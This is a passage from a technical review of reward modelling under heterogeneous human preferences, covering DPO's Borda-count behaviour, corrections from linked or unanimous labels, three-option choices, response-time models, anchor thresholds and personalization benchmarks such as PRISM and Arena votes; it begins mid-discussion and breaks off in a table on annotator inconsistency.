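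Waiting longer between the two questions gives people time to forget their first answer, but also gives their tastes time to change. A real change of mind lowers the estimate, because the method counts it as wavering. Two answers on the same afternoon can raise the estimate, because they may share a mood that won't last until the next day. The "persistent" part of the disagreement is therefore whatever lasts over the chosen interval. Experiments are needed to measure how much real annotators contradict themselves.

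Published data seldom allow such a check. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two collections in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of responses, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Working out how much of this disagreement is persistent would also require knowing how often each person disagrees with themselves. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), collections that have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's labels are scarce. HelpSteer2, for instance, does not identify its annotators. Even where a platform links votes to users, each user may have cast only a few. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a platform with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

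### Why the average reward needs linked answers

Sometimes a developer has to build one chatbot for everyone and wants it to score well on the average of people's reward functions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies what this requires when people belong to several user types.

They choose the average because comparisons determine each person's reward only up to an added constant. Suppose one person gives replies A and B rewards of 0 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 2. A developer who wants to make the lowest reward as high as possible would choose B, whose lowest reward is 2, compared with 0 for A. Adding 5 to the first person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, but the developer would now choose A, whose lowest reward is 3, compared with 2 for B. B has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove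 that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards ranks replies independently of these constants. Weighting everyone equally is then the natural choice.

Anonymous choices do not reveal which reply has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which A's reward minus B's is 0.5 for the 90% of people who slightly prefer A, and −10.5 for the 10% who find A offensive. The average difference is 0.45 − 1.05 = −0.6, so B is better on average. But people choose A 56% of the time, the same rate as if everyone preferred A by 0.24, so no number of anonymous choices between A and B can distinguish the two populations.

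The general proof uses populations in which a small minority has a strong preference and everyone else is indifferent. If 1% of people prefer A by 100, the average reward gap is 1 and people choose A 50.5% of the time. If the 1% prefer B by 100 instead, the average gap is −1 and people choose A 49.5% of the time. Making the minority smaller and its preference proportionally stronger keeps the average gap at 1 or −1, while both percentages approach 50. An algorithm would then have to draw opposite conclusions from nearly identical data. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can beat guessing by a fixed margin for every population if the number of answers it needs may depend only on the average rewards. This holds for any preference model in which the choice probability changes continuously with the reward gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026)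 avoids the problem by also recording how long people take to choose.

### Direct preference optimization

Shirali and colleagues apply this result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to tune a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The developer wants responses with a high reward, but also wants the tuned model to stay close to a reference model, usually the version before tuning. The best compromise gives response y the probability

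π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, β sets how closely to follow that model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward gap between two responses:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model, then adjusts the language model to maximize the probability of the observed choices. If β is 1 and the ratio of one response's probability to another's becomes 2.7 times what it was, the first response's implied reward has risen by about 1 relative to the second's.

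When people differ, the share who choose A is the average of σ(gap) over people. DPO treats it as σ(average gap). These generally differ because σ is curved, so an extreme preference moves the share much less than it moves the average gap. In the example with the offensive reply, DPO would learn a gap of 0.24 in favour of A.

With unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative, which social choice theory calls the Borda count. This ranking can favour a compromise that few people want. Suppose one type of reader gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, a second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third 0, 1 and 0. If the types are equally common, short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet people choose the medium summary over each of the others 50.3% of the time,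 so DPO ranks it first.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives appear in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each alternative appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top choice for 136. They report that the Borda count and the average reward agreed on most questions, often because the groups gave similar answers.

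### A correction from pairs of labels

Two linked answers allow a partial repair. Write Δ for one person's reward gap in favour of A, Δ̄ for its average over people and V for its variance. Expanding σ around Δ̄ gives

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) · V.

Plain DPO keeps only the first term. The second term requires V to correct for differences between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over the answers, as almost all practical methods do, can estimate V consistently from anonymous data.

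To get V from linked answers, let J₁ be the chance that the same person chooses A both times, and J₂ the chance that the person chooses A first and B second. If the two answers are independent given the person, then

J₁ = E[σ(Δ)²] and J₂ = E[σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

Adding them gives J₁ + J₂ = E[σ(Δ)], which is the overall chance of choosing A. The variance of the choice probability is therefore

Var[σ(Δ)] = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

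So far this is exact, and with forced choices it equals a quarter of τ. The last step, from choice probabilities to rewards, is an approximation. Close to the average, σ is nearly a straight line with slope σ′(Δ̄), so the variance of σ(Δ) is about σ′(Δ̄)² times the variance of Δ:

V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)².

For the two types of student, J₁ is 0.365 and J₂ is 0.185, so the choice probability has a variance of 0.0625. Their reward gaps in favour of the short reply are 1.39 and −0.85, which average 0.27. Plain DPO would learn a gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The formula gives V as about 1.04 instead of the true 1.25, but the corrected equation still gives an average gap of 0.27.

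The correction can also fail badly. Suppose 5% of students detest short replies, with a gap of −20, while half of the rest choose the short reply 80% of the time and the other half choose it 36% of the time. These students have almost exactly the same J₁ and J₂ as the two types, so the corrected method again gives 0.27, but their true average gap is −0.62. Two answers per person are enough to estimate the variance of the choice probabilities, but someone who chooses the short reply one time in a thousand looks almost the same as someone who does so one time in a billion, and the difference between them has a large effect on the average reward.

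In practice, this method does not require anyone to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict how likely one person is to give any pair of answers to two questions, which may differ, and then enter the same question for both. This avoids the problem of people remembering their first answer, but if the data contain no repeats, the estimate depends on how well the network generalises to a case it has not seen. They tested the correction only on an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three user types. Plain DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The corrected version came closer to the best policy when they made the correction stronger than the theory prescribes.

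### Labels from every user type

An exact method exists when much more is known about the annotators. Suppose the types are equally common and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person of a given type chooses A are e^Δ, where Δ is that type's reward gap between A and B. When the types all agree, the odds that they chose A are the product of these odds over the types, so the logarithm of that product is the sum of the reward gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

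In the student example, the probability that both types choose the short reply is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that both choose the long one is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Half of log(0.24/0.14) is 0.27, the true average. But the types disagree the other 62% of the time, and the method discards those labels. With ten types that each choose either reply with probability 0.5, the method would keep only one pair in 512.

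Shirali and colleagues prove that, with four or more types, a consistent loss function cannot use the labels on which the types disagree, even when the vote is nine to one. Their proof covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the tuned and reference models assign. To be consistent, such a loss must have its minimum at the average reward gap, whatever the types' individual choice probabilities are.

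The researchers tested this method by training the language model Llama-3-8B on about 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Three artificial annotator types preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The ordinary methods received one label per pair from a random type. For the new loss, the researchers repeatedly sampled labels from all three types until the labels agreed. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward, averaged over five runs.

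| | One anonymous label per pair | Unanimous labels | Gain in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Policy tuned directly | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The new loss did better in every run, but the comparison doesn't account for its main drawback, which is that it needs more answers. The researchers repeated the sampling until the types agreed, so they lost no pairs to disagreement, but each label took at least three simulated answers instead of one. The ordinary methods might also have improved with three times as many answers. With real people, the procedure would need either new representatives of each type for every attempt or annotators whose repeated answers are independent.

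### Averaging individual rewards

Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct approach that is consistent and uses data efficiently. It learns a separate reward model for each user type, averages the models, relabels the comparisons with the average and then tunes the language model with DPO or a similar method. Disagreements are no longer a problem, because each type's labels train only that type's reward model. The drawback is having to train and store several models.

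This works only if the individual rewards are identifiable, so it requires everything that learning one person's reward function from comparisons requires. Two linked answers are not enough, because the analyst must either know each annotator's type or have enough answers from each person to fit a model. When people always answer a given comparison the same way, only a penalty or prior keeps their estimated reward gaps finite, and that choice then largely determines the average.

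Averaging also requires a common unit of reward. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards does not affect the average gap, but changing the person's noise scale does. Suppose two students have equally strong and opposite preferences, and one answers with half the noise of the other. With the usual formula, their estimated gaps might be 2 and −1, so the average would be 0.5, in favor of the less noisy student's preference. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the same function turns reward gaps into choice probabilities for every type, which comparisons alone can't test.

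## Asking for more than a binary choice

Two answers linked to the same person show whether people differ, but linking them requires a record of who answered. A richer question can supply some of the missing information without that record. A person can pick a favourite from three replies instead of two, or judge whether a single reply is good enough. An analyst can also record how long each choice takes.

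### An even split on every question

Suppose half of the students have user weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. If two replies differ in their features by Δ, the share of students who choose the first is

½σ(w · Δ) + ½σ(−w · Δ) = ½,

because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). This holds for every pair of replies and every w. If w is (1, −0.5), half of the students like examples and dislike length, and the other half have the reverse tastes. If w is (10, −5), they have the same tastes but choose far more consistently. If w is (0, 0), nobody cares about either feature. When each student answers once and anonymously, all three populations split 50–50 on every question. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that one binary choice per person does not identify the distribution of weights, even with unlimited people.

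People with opposite weights also cancel out within a larger population. If 30% of students have weights w, 30% have −w and the rest have other weights, we could replace the 60% in the first two groups with people who choose by tossing a coin, and the split of answers would stay the same for every pair.

An exact balance is unusual. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if a population consists of just two Bradley–Terry types, comparisons identify both except in special cases that together have measure zero. But the types are hard to estimate when a population is close to such a case. If 51% of students have a weight of 1 on examples and 49% have a weight of −1, they choose the reply with one more example 50.5% of the time and the reply with two more 50.8% of the time. An analyst has to infer the size of the weights from these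 small deviations from 50%. After a million answers to each question, the standard error is still about a tenth of the first deviation.

### Why a third option helps

Suppose each student sees three replies of equal length, with zero, one and two worked examples, and picks a favourite. The Bradley–Terry model extends to this case by making the chance of each choice proportional to e^reward. A student with a weight of 1 on examples picks the three replies with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. A student with a weight of −1 picks them with the same probabilities in reverse order.

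| Students' weights on examples | Any two replies | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The middle reply is nobody's favourite, so people choose it less often when they have a strong preference in either direction. In a comparison of two replies, opposite preferences cancel out instead.

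One set of three replies is not enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The middle reply would also get 24% if 41% of students were split equally between weights of 2 and −2 and the other 59% did not care about examples. Replies with zero, two and four examples would distinguish the two populations, because the middle reply would then get 12% in the original population and 20% in this one.

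The general reason is easiest to see when the replies differ only slightly. If two replies differ by s examples, the share of students who choose the one with more is

½ + s · E[w]/4 − s³ · E[w³]/48 + …,

where E is the average over students. If three replies are s examples apart, the middle one gets

⅓ − s² · E[w²]/9 + ….

Pairwise choices therefore provide information about the average weight and the average cube of the weight, but never about the average square, which measures how strong preferences are regardless of direction. Choices among three options provide the missing terms.

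### What the theorem requires

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) prove the general result in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, an econometrics paper. If an unlimited number of people each pick a favourite once from at least three options, their choices uniquely determine the distribution of weights. The analyst doesn't need to assume that the distribution is bell-shaped or has a fixed number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to chatbot responses and restate its other conditions.

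The first is that very large weights must be rare enough for the averages of w, w², w³ and so on to determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this, as does any distribution with a maximum weight. A lognormal distribution does not, but there is little reason to expect such extreme weights in judgements of text.

The second condition is harder to meet. The features of each option must be able to vary slightly in every direction around zero, independently of one another. Fox and colleagues need only this local variation, whereas related proofs require some features to take very large values. But the number of examples in a reply can change only in whole steps, and adding an example usually adds length. If the features come from a language model, there may be thousands of them, and no collection of real replies will vary freely in all those directions.

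The third condition is that people's weights are unrelated to the options they see. Researchers can ensure this by assigning questions and responses at random. The condition fails if users write their own questions, because programmers, for example, ask about different things from poets and may also want a different style of answer.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person's choices follow the logistic form. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward functions as an open question. The logistic assumption matters more with three options than with two, because it implies that adding a third reply does not change a person's relative odds of choosing the other two. If some people pick the middle reply as a safe compromise, its share rises, and the analyst will underestimate how much people disagree.

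### Training a model for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a practical method, EM-DPO, which combines DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. It assumes a fixed number of user types and trains one copy of a language model for each.

The first step uses Bayes' rule, as with the two types of student, to estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. The copy for each type gives the probabilities of the annotator's answers if the annotator belongs to that type.

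The second step trains every copy with DPO on all the answers, but weights each answer by these probabilities. If there are two types and an annotator has an 82% probability of belonging to the first, that annotator's answers count 82% towards the first copy and 18% towards the second. The method also updates the estimated share of each type. For choices among three options, the loss uses the three-way formula instead of the logistic function. The result depends on the initial grouping of annotators, which comes from a simpler clustering method. The researchers choose the number of types by testing several numbers on separate data.

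### The personality experiment

To test the value of a third option, Chidambaram and colleagues created artificial users who each made one choice, among either two or three short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The users have one of three personalities, which weight these traits differently. The first, shared by 30% of users, has weights of 3 on openness, 2 on extraversion and −2.5 on neuroticism. Another 30% have the opposite weights, and the remaining 40% have weights of 2 on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

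The table shows how often the trained models correctly predicted new choices. For methods that train several models, it gives the result for the model that best suited each personality.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple clustering, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
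| Simple clustering, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With EM-DPO, the third option raised accuracy by 6.9 and 3.4 points for the two opposed personalities, where the theory predicts it should matter. For the third personality, which has no opposite, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and a single model for everyone did better than every method that had to discover the types. The margin by which the models favoured the chosen phrase still rose for all three personalities.

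This is weak evidence for the theorem. The researchers list 256 evaluation examples in their settings. If they measured each accuracy on that many, even the largest gain is only about one and a half standard errors. Choosing a favourite among three phrases also gives two comparisons instead of one, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Simple clustering improved slightly too. The phrases also have only a few possible scores, so they don't vary in the way the theorem requires.

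In a second test, each of 1,500 artificial users from four countries gave 32 binary answers. Linking each user's answers gave EM-DPO much more information about that user. It predicted choices 1 to 3 points better than a single model for Britain and Pakistan, but about 1 to 2 points worse for Indonesia and Mexico.

### From a distribution to one person

Even if we know exactly how weights are distributed across people, we still don't know each person's weights. Suppose we know that half of the students have a weight of 1 on examples and half have −1. A student who picks the reply with two examples has a weight of 1 with probability 88%, but one who picks the reply with one example is still equally likely to have either weight.

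The distribution is useful as a prior for an individual student. It describes the population correctly without requiring a guess about the number of types, and the student's further answers can update it by Bayes' rule. But those answers must still satisfy the rank condition to determine the student's weights without relying on the population.

For a user who has not given any answers, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models for the different types into one that minimises the largest loss of reward for any type. In the personality experiment, this loss was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for ordinary DPO. The combined model protects minorities but is not personalised to the user.

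### How long a choice takes

Response times can contain information about how strongly a person prefers one option to another, even if they always make the same choice from a given pair. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While a person compares A with B, evidence accumulates as a random walk that starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, the reward of A minus the reward of B. The person chooses A if the walk reaches a boundary b first, or B if it reaches −b first. The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average response time is b · tanh(bv)/v, or b² if v is zero.

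| Drift v, with b = 2 | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| 2.5 | 99.995% | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 0.4 seconds |

The last two rows are nearly impossible to distinguish from choices alone, but the choice takes twice as long in one as in the other. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly v/b. This ratio is 1.25 and 2.5 in the last two rows, so it recovers the relative sizes of gaps that would both look infinite in a standard fit.

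Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) turn this ratio into an estimator for one person in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. For an answer z that took time t, their loss is

½t · g² − z · g,

where g is the predicted ratio. On average, this is smallest when g equals the true ratio. If g is a weighted sum of features and the comparisons determine all the weights, the loss has a finite minimum even for someone who always chooses the same way. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n answers, as it does with logistic regression, so the times add information without changing the rate.

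They tested the method on people choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times gave better predictions than using choices alone, and led to higher estimates of people's patience. This is direct evidence that response times can help estimate one person's preferences, though choosing between sums of money involves far fewer relevant features than choosing between chatbot replies.

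*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), uses response times to adapt to new people from fewer answers. It trains GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, using data from 42 people who chose between lotteries over foods. For people outside the training data, accuracy after 16 answers was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without. After four answers, it was 60.5% with them and 58.1% without. The participants had already rated every food, and the model received those ratings as features, so it only had to learn how people combine them.

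Sun and colleagues also argue that adapting to unseen people from binary choices alone is impossible. Their proof covers a simplified network that must convert an average of the answers into weights by a fixed linear rule. Logistic regression does not have this restriction and can recover one person's weights from the same choices, so the limitation comes from the network. Their positive theorem averages response times over many annotators of the same type, so it applies more to a user type than to a single person.

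### One timed answer from each person

Response times can also reveal a population's average reward gap when each person answers once and anonymously. In the earlier example, the 10% of people who find the reply offensive would reject it about five times as fast as the others make their choices. If everyone slightly preferred the reply, the same share of people would choose it, but these quick rejections would be missing.

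*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a consistent estimator for this average. It multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on the response time, then averages the results over people. For quick answers the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time and b is the boundary. With b = 2, an answer after 0.4 seconds counts for more than twice as much as one after 0.8 seconds. The method estimates b from the fastest answers, which makes it vulnerable to people who click without reading, since their choices would count as very strong preferences.

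The theorem assumes that everyone has the same boundary and so is equally cautious. Someone with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 4 would take 7.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for someone with the same drift and a boundary of 2. A single slow answer may therefore come from a weak preference or a cautious person. Many answers from one person can distinguish these explanations, because the choices determine b · v and the times determine v/b. If each person gives only one answer, an analyst can't learn individual boundaries, and the estimate of b approaches the lowest boundary in the population.

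Even many timed answers do not put everyone's rewards on a common scale. The model assumes that the noise in the evidence is the same for everyone, and we cannot test this from choices and response times, because doubling one person's drift, boundary and noise together would change neither.

In a test on the money choices, the researchers sampled up to 5,000 anonymous answers from 98 people and compared the estimated weights with a target, the average of weights fitted to each person separately. The estimate's direction was about 4 degrees from the target with response times and 6.5 degrees without them. Both estimates were close, and the target itself came from a Bradley–Terry fit to choices.

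Applying this to text is harder because people have to read the replies first. The paper corrects for a fixed delay, but reading time varies with the text's length and difficulty.

### Ranking a person's own choices by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, assumes only that a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference within a group of similar comparisons. It doesn't require an exact relationship between response time and reward. A group can consist of one annotator's answers, so it doesn't matter that some annotators are slower than others.

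Suppose a student chooses A over B in two seconds and C over D in five. The method ranks the first choice above the second, and places an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom. If the reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of this ranking is

e²/(e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 0.49.

If it predicts gaps of 1 and 2 instead, the probability is 0.22. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the faster choice, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would be the same for both predictions. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so the same data set can include answers without a time.

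In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds, and a method that assumed the same relationship between response time and reward for all of them did worse than one that ignored response times.

On real text, however, ranking by response time did not help. The test used MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time did not help because annotators also had to fill in other fields, such as reasons for their choice, which obscured the time taken to decide. Ranking by whether an annotator called the preference "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

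Agreement among the four annotators was the signal that worked. Using it raised accuracy on the benchmark by 3 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, which may have little to do with how strongly one of them holds it. ResponseRank could help estimate one person's reward function from that person's own response times or stated strengths, but on real data the reduction in pairs came from comparing several people's answers.

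### Two absolute thresholds

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of a reward, even with a third option or response times, but a judgement of a single reply can. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use two such judgements, called anchors, to learn both a reply's average reward and how much that reward varies.

They assume that the reward of a response follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that response A beats response B is then

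Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As in the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale, comparisons cannot determine the level of the rewards or the overall size of their spread.

Now suppose annotators also judge whether each reply is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Call the two thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. If the shares of judgements that pass them are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, then

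s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a reply that passes them 69% and 31% of the time has z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. A reply that passes them 60% and 40% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, because many combinations of mean and standard deviation give the same pass rate.

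Fang and colleagues tested the method on four collections with several judgements per pair. With one model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, at least two of the three anchored versions did slightly worse than the ordinary model. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model rather than people. The model scored every response, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed points in the score distribution. The gains may therefore come partly from copying a stronger model's judgements.

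In these data, the spread mixes disagreement between annotators with each annotator's own inconsistency, so it describes a population. If one person judged replies against two thresholds, the same formulas would apply, but the spread would measure only that person's inconsistency. These judgements would distinguish a student who is delighted with every reply from one who finds them all useless. They would also reintroduce the main weakness of rating scales, because what the student calls acceptable may change from day to day.

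## Tests on real people and the stability of their preferences

Most tests of personal reward models use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers write. Such users never misread a question, get bored or change their minds, and personal models have improved on a single shared model by much more with them than with real people. A full test would have the same person make the comparisons, judge the responses the fitted model picks, and do both again on another day. PReF's study with 28 volunteers did all of this except the repeat on another day. Larger studies replace more of these steps with someone else's judgement or a model's prediction.

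### Five or six conversations per person

Tests of these methods on people mostly use either judgements of Reddit summaries or the PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM's 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, or five to six per person. They wrote their own prompts, and at the start of each conversation they saw up to four responses from different models. They scored each response from 1 to 100 and continued with the model whose response they had scored highest. In total, they gave about 46 scores per person.

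Researchers turn the scores into comparisons by checking which response scored higher. Four responses to one prompt give six comparisons, which can't contradict one another because they come from a single set of scores. Someone who would waver if asked to make each comparison separately therefore looks perfectly consistent. This removes some of the variation that the Bradley–Terry model uses to measure reward gaps.

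Apart from LoRe's disputed result, personal models have been less than two points more accurate than a common model on these data, and sometimes less accurate. This may be because five or six conversations are too few to learn someone's taste, because people agree about most responses, or because their scores change so much between occasions that there is little to learn. More answers from each person would help in the first case, but not much in the other two. Accuracy on PRISM alone can't distinguish these explanations.

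### Who decides which answer the user prefers

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the test *Personalized RewardBench* from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from an existing collection, with a list of criteria for what would satisfy the person who asked it. Google's language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote two responses to each question, one following the criteria and one deliberately avoiding them, and the first counts as the user's choice. Five annotators and a final checker reviewed the pairs, but the people who had asked the questions did not. The labels therefore show which response meets the criteria, which may not be the one the user would have chosen.

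The annotators also scored every response from 1 to 5. Chosen responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subjects for how well they met the personal criteria, and rejected ones averaged between 1.44 and 1.49. The rejected responses also scored lower on every measure of general quality, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user. For questions about society, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for chosen responses and 4.30 for rejected ones. A model that knows nothing about the user can therefore often find the chosen response by picking the more helpful one.

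Gemini-3-Flash, a model in this position, achieved the best result, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions. It averaged 74.8% over all 2,830 questions. Ma and colleagues withheld the users' profiles in this test because adding them to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. The score is therefore for a common model and doesn't limit how well a personal one could do. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the responses it was judging, which may have helped it.

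The benchmark also includes versions of VPL and PAL. VPL beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 6 and 10 points in two subjects and did one point worse in the third, while PAL stayed close to chance. Both methods normally learn from several answers by the same person, but the data contain only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how either method works with a user's own comparisons.

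Ma and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in practice. They used reward models to pick the best of several responses and to train language models by reinforcement learning. They report that the benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting responses better than earlier benchmarks did. However, they judged that quality by personal criteria, which the benchmark also uses. The correlation supports using the benchmark to find reward models that satisfy written criteria, but does not show that the users would like the responses.

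Replacing human judges with language models can change the result. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 chatbot conversations from 50 real users. Language models inferred facts and preferences from the conversations, selected those relevant to a new prompt, and wrote a personalised response. Human judges found this response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, but language-model judges widely rated it as better. PReF's main test and P-RLHF's test on PRISM both used language-model judges, so their win rates may be higher than they would have been with human judges.

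Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' predictions correlated only modestly with how people rated the responses. The models had to predict whether a response used information about a user well, which is a different task from fitting one person's reward function to that person's comparisons. Still, the result suggests that training on human ratings is not an easy way to replace human judges.

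### Tastes estimated from public votes

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied choices that people had made for themselves on Arena, a public website. Users type a prompt, see two responses from unnamed models, and vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers used 115,396 of these votes, from 2024 and 2025, to estimate how tastes vary among users.

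In this model, the reward of a response is a weighted sum of 13 style features, such as length, tables, emoji and links, plus terms for its accuracy and for the language model that wrote it. Another language model judged the accuracy. The style weights follow bell curves across users and also shift with the prompt. Users can reject both responses, and this third choice helps to identify how widely their tastes vary.

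The weight on including a table, for example, has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.78 across users. For a typical prompt, a user with the average weight chooses a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. A user one standard deviation above the average does so 72% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below does so 35% of the time. Overall, 42% of users prefer responses without tables.

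Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users by drawing weights from these distributions. They collected responses from ten language models to 4,916 prompts and asked how much a system would gain by choosing a response for each user. The table shows how often the simulated users would prefer the system's choice to the response of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on average.

| What the system knows | Predicted win rate |
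|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten responses | 54% |
| The user's tastes, before any response exists | 55% |
| The prompt, all ten responses and the user's tastes | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| The prompt, the user's tastes and ten responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing the user, and much of it is possible with a single language model. The model's responses to the same prompt vary enough that a system can often find one that suits the user better. Learning a user's tastes from ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap in average reward between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the user, and 40 comparisons closed 58%.

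The win rates in the table come from simulated users, not real people. The fitted model supplied these users' tastes and predicted which responses they would prefer, so the win rates are right only if the model is. The model also treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't be used to separate lasting differences between users from tastes that change from one vote to the next. If tastes changed at random with every vote, a user's 40 past votes would not help predict the next one.

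Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that all the variation is between people. Arena links some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, but their estimate does not use those links. If part of the variation is within people, the 65% estimate is too high for any system that has to learn tastes from past choices.

### Asking the same person again

How well a model can predict someone's choices depends on how often that person would repeat them. Let a be the chance that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, the accuracy of a perfect model of that person lies between

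a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The lower limit applies if the person has a firm preference on some questions and tosses a coin on the rest. The upper limit applies if the person is equally uncertain about every question. The best possible model would therefore predict between 80% and 89% of the choices of someone who repeats 80% of their answers. For someone who repeats 65%, the range is 65% to 77%. Without knowing a, we can't tell whether a model that predicts 65% of a person's choices is poor or close to the best possible.

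Datasets of judgements about chatbots rarely repeat a question, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, where people score a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
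| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

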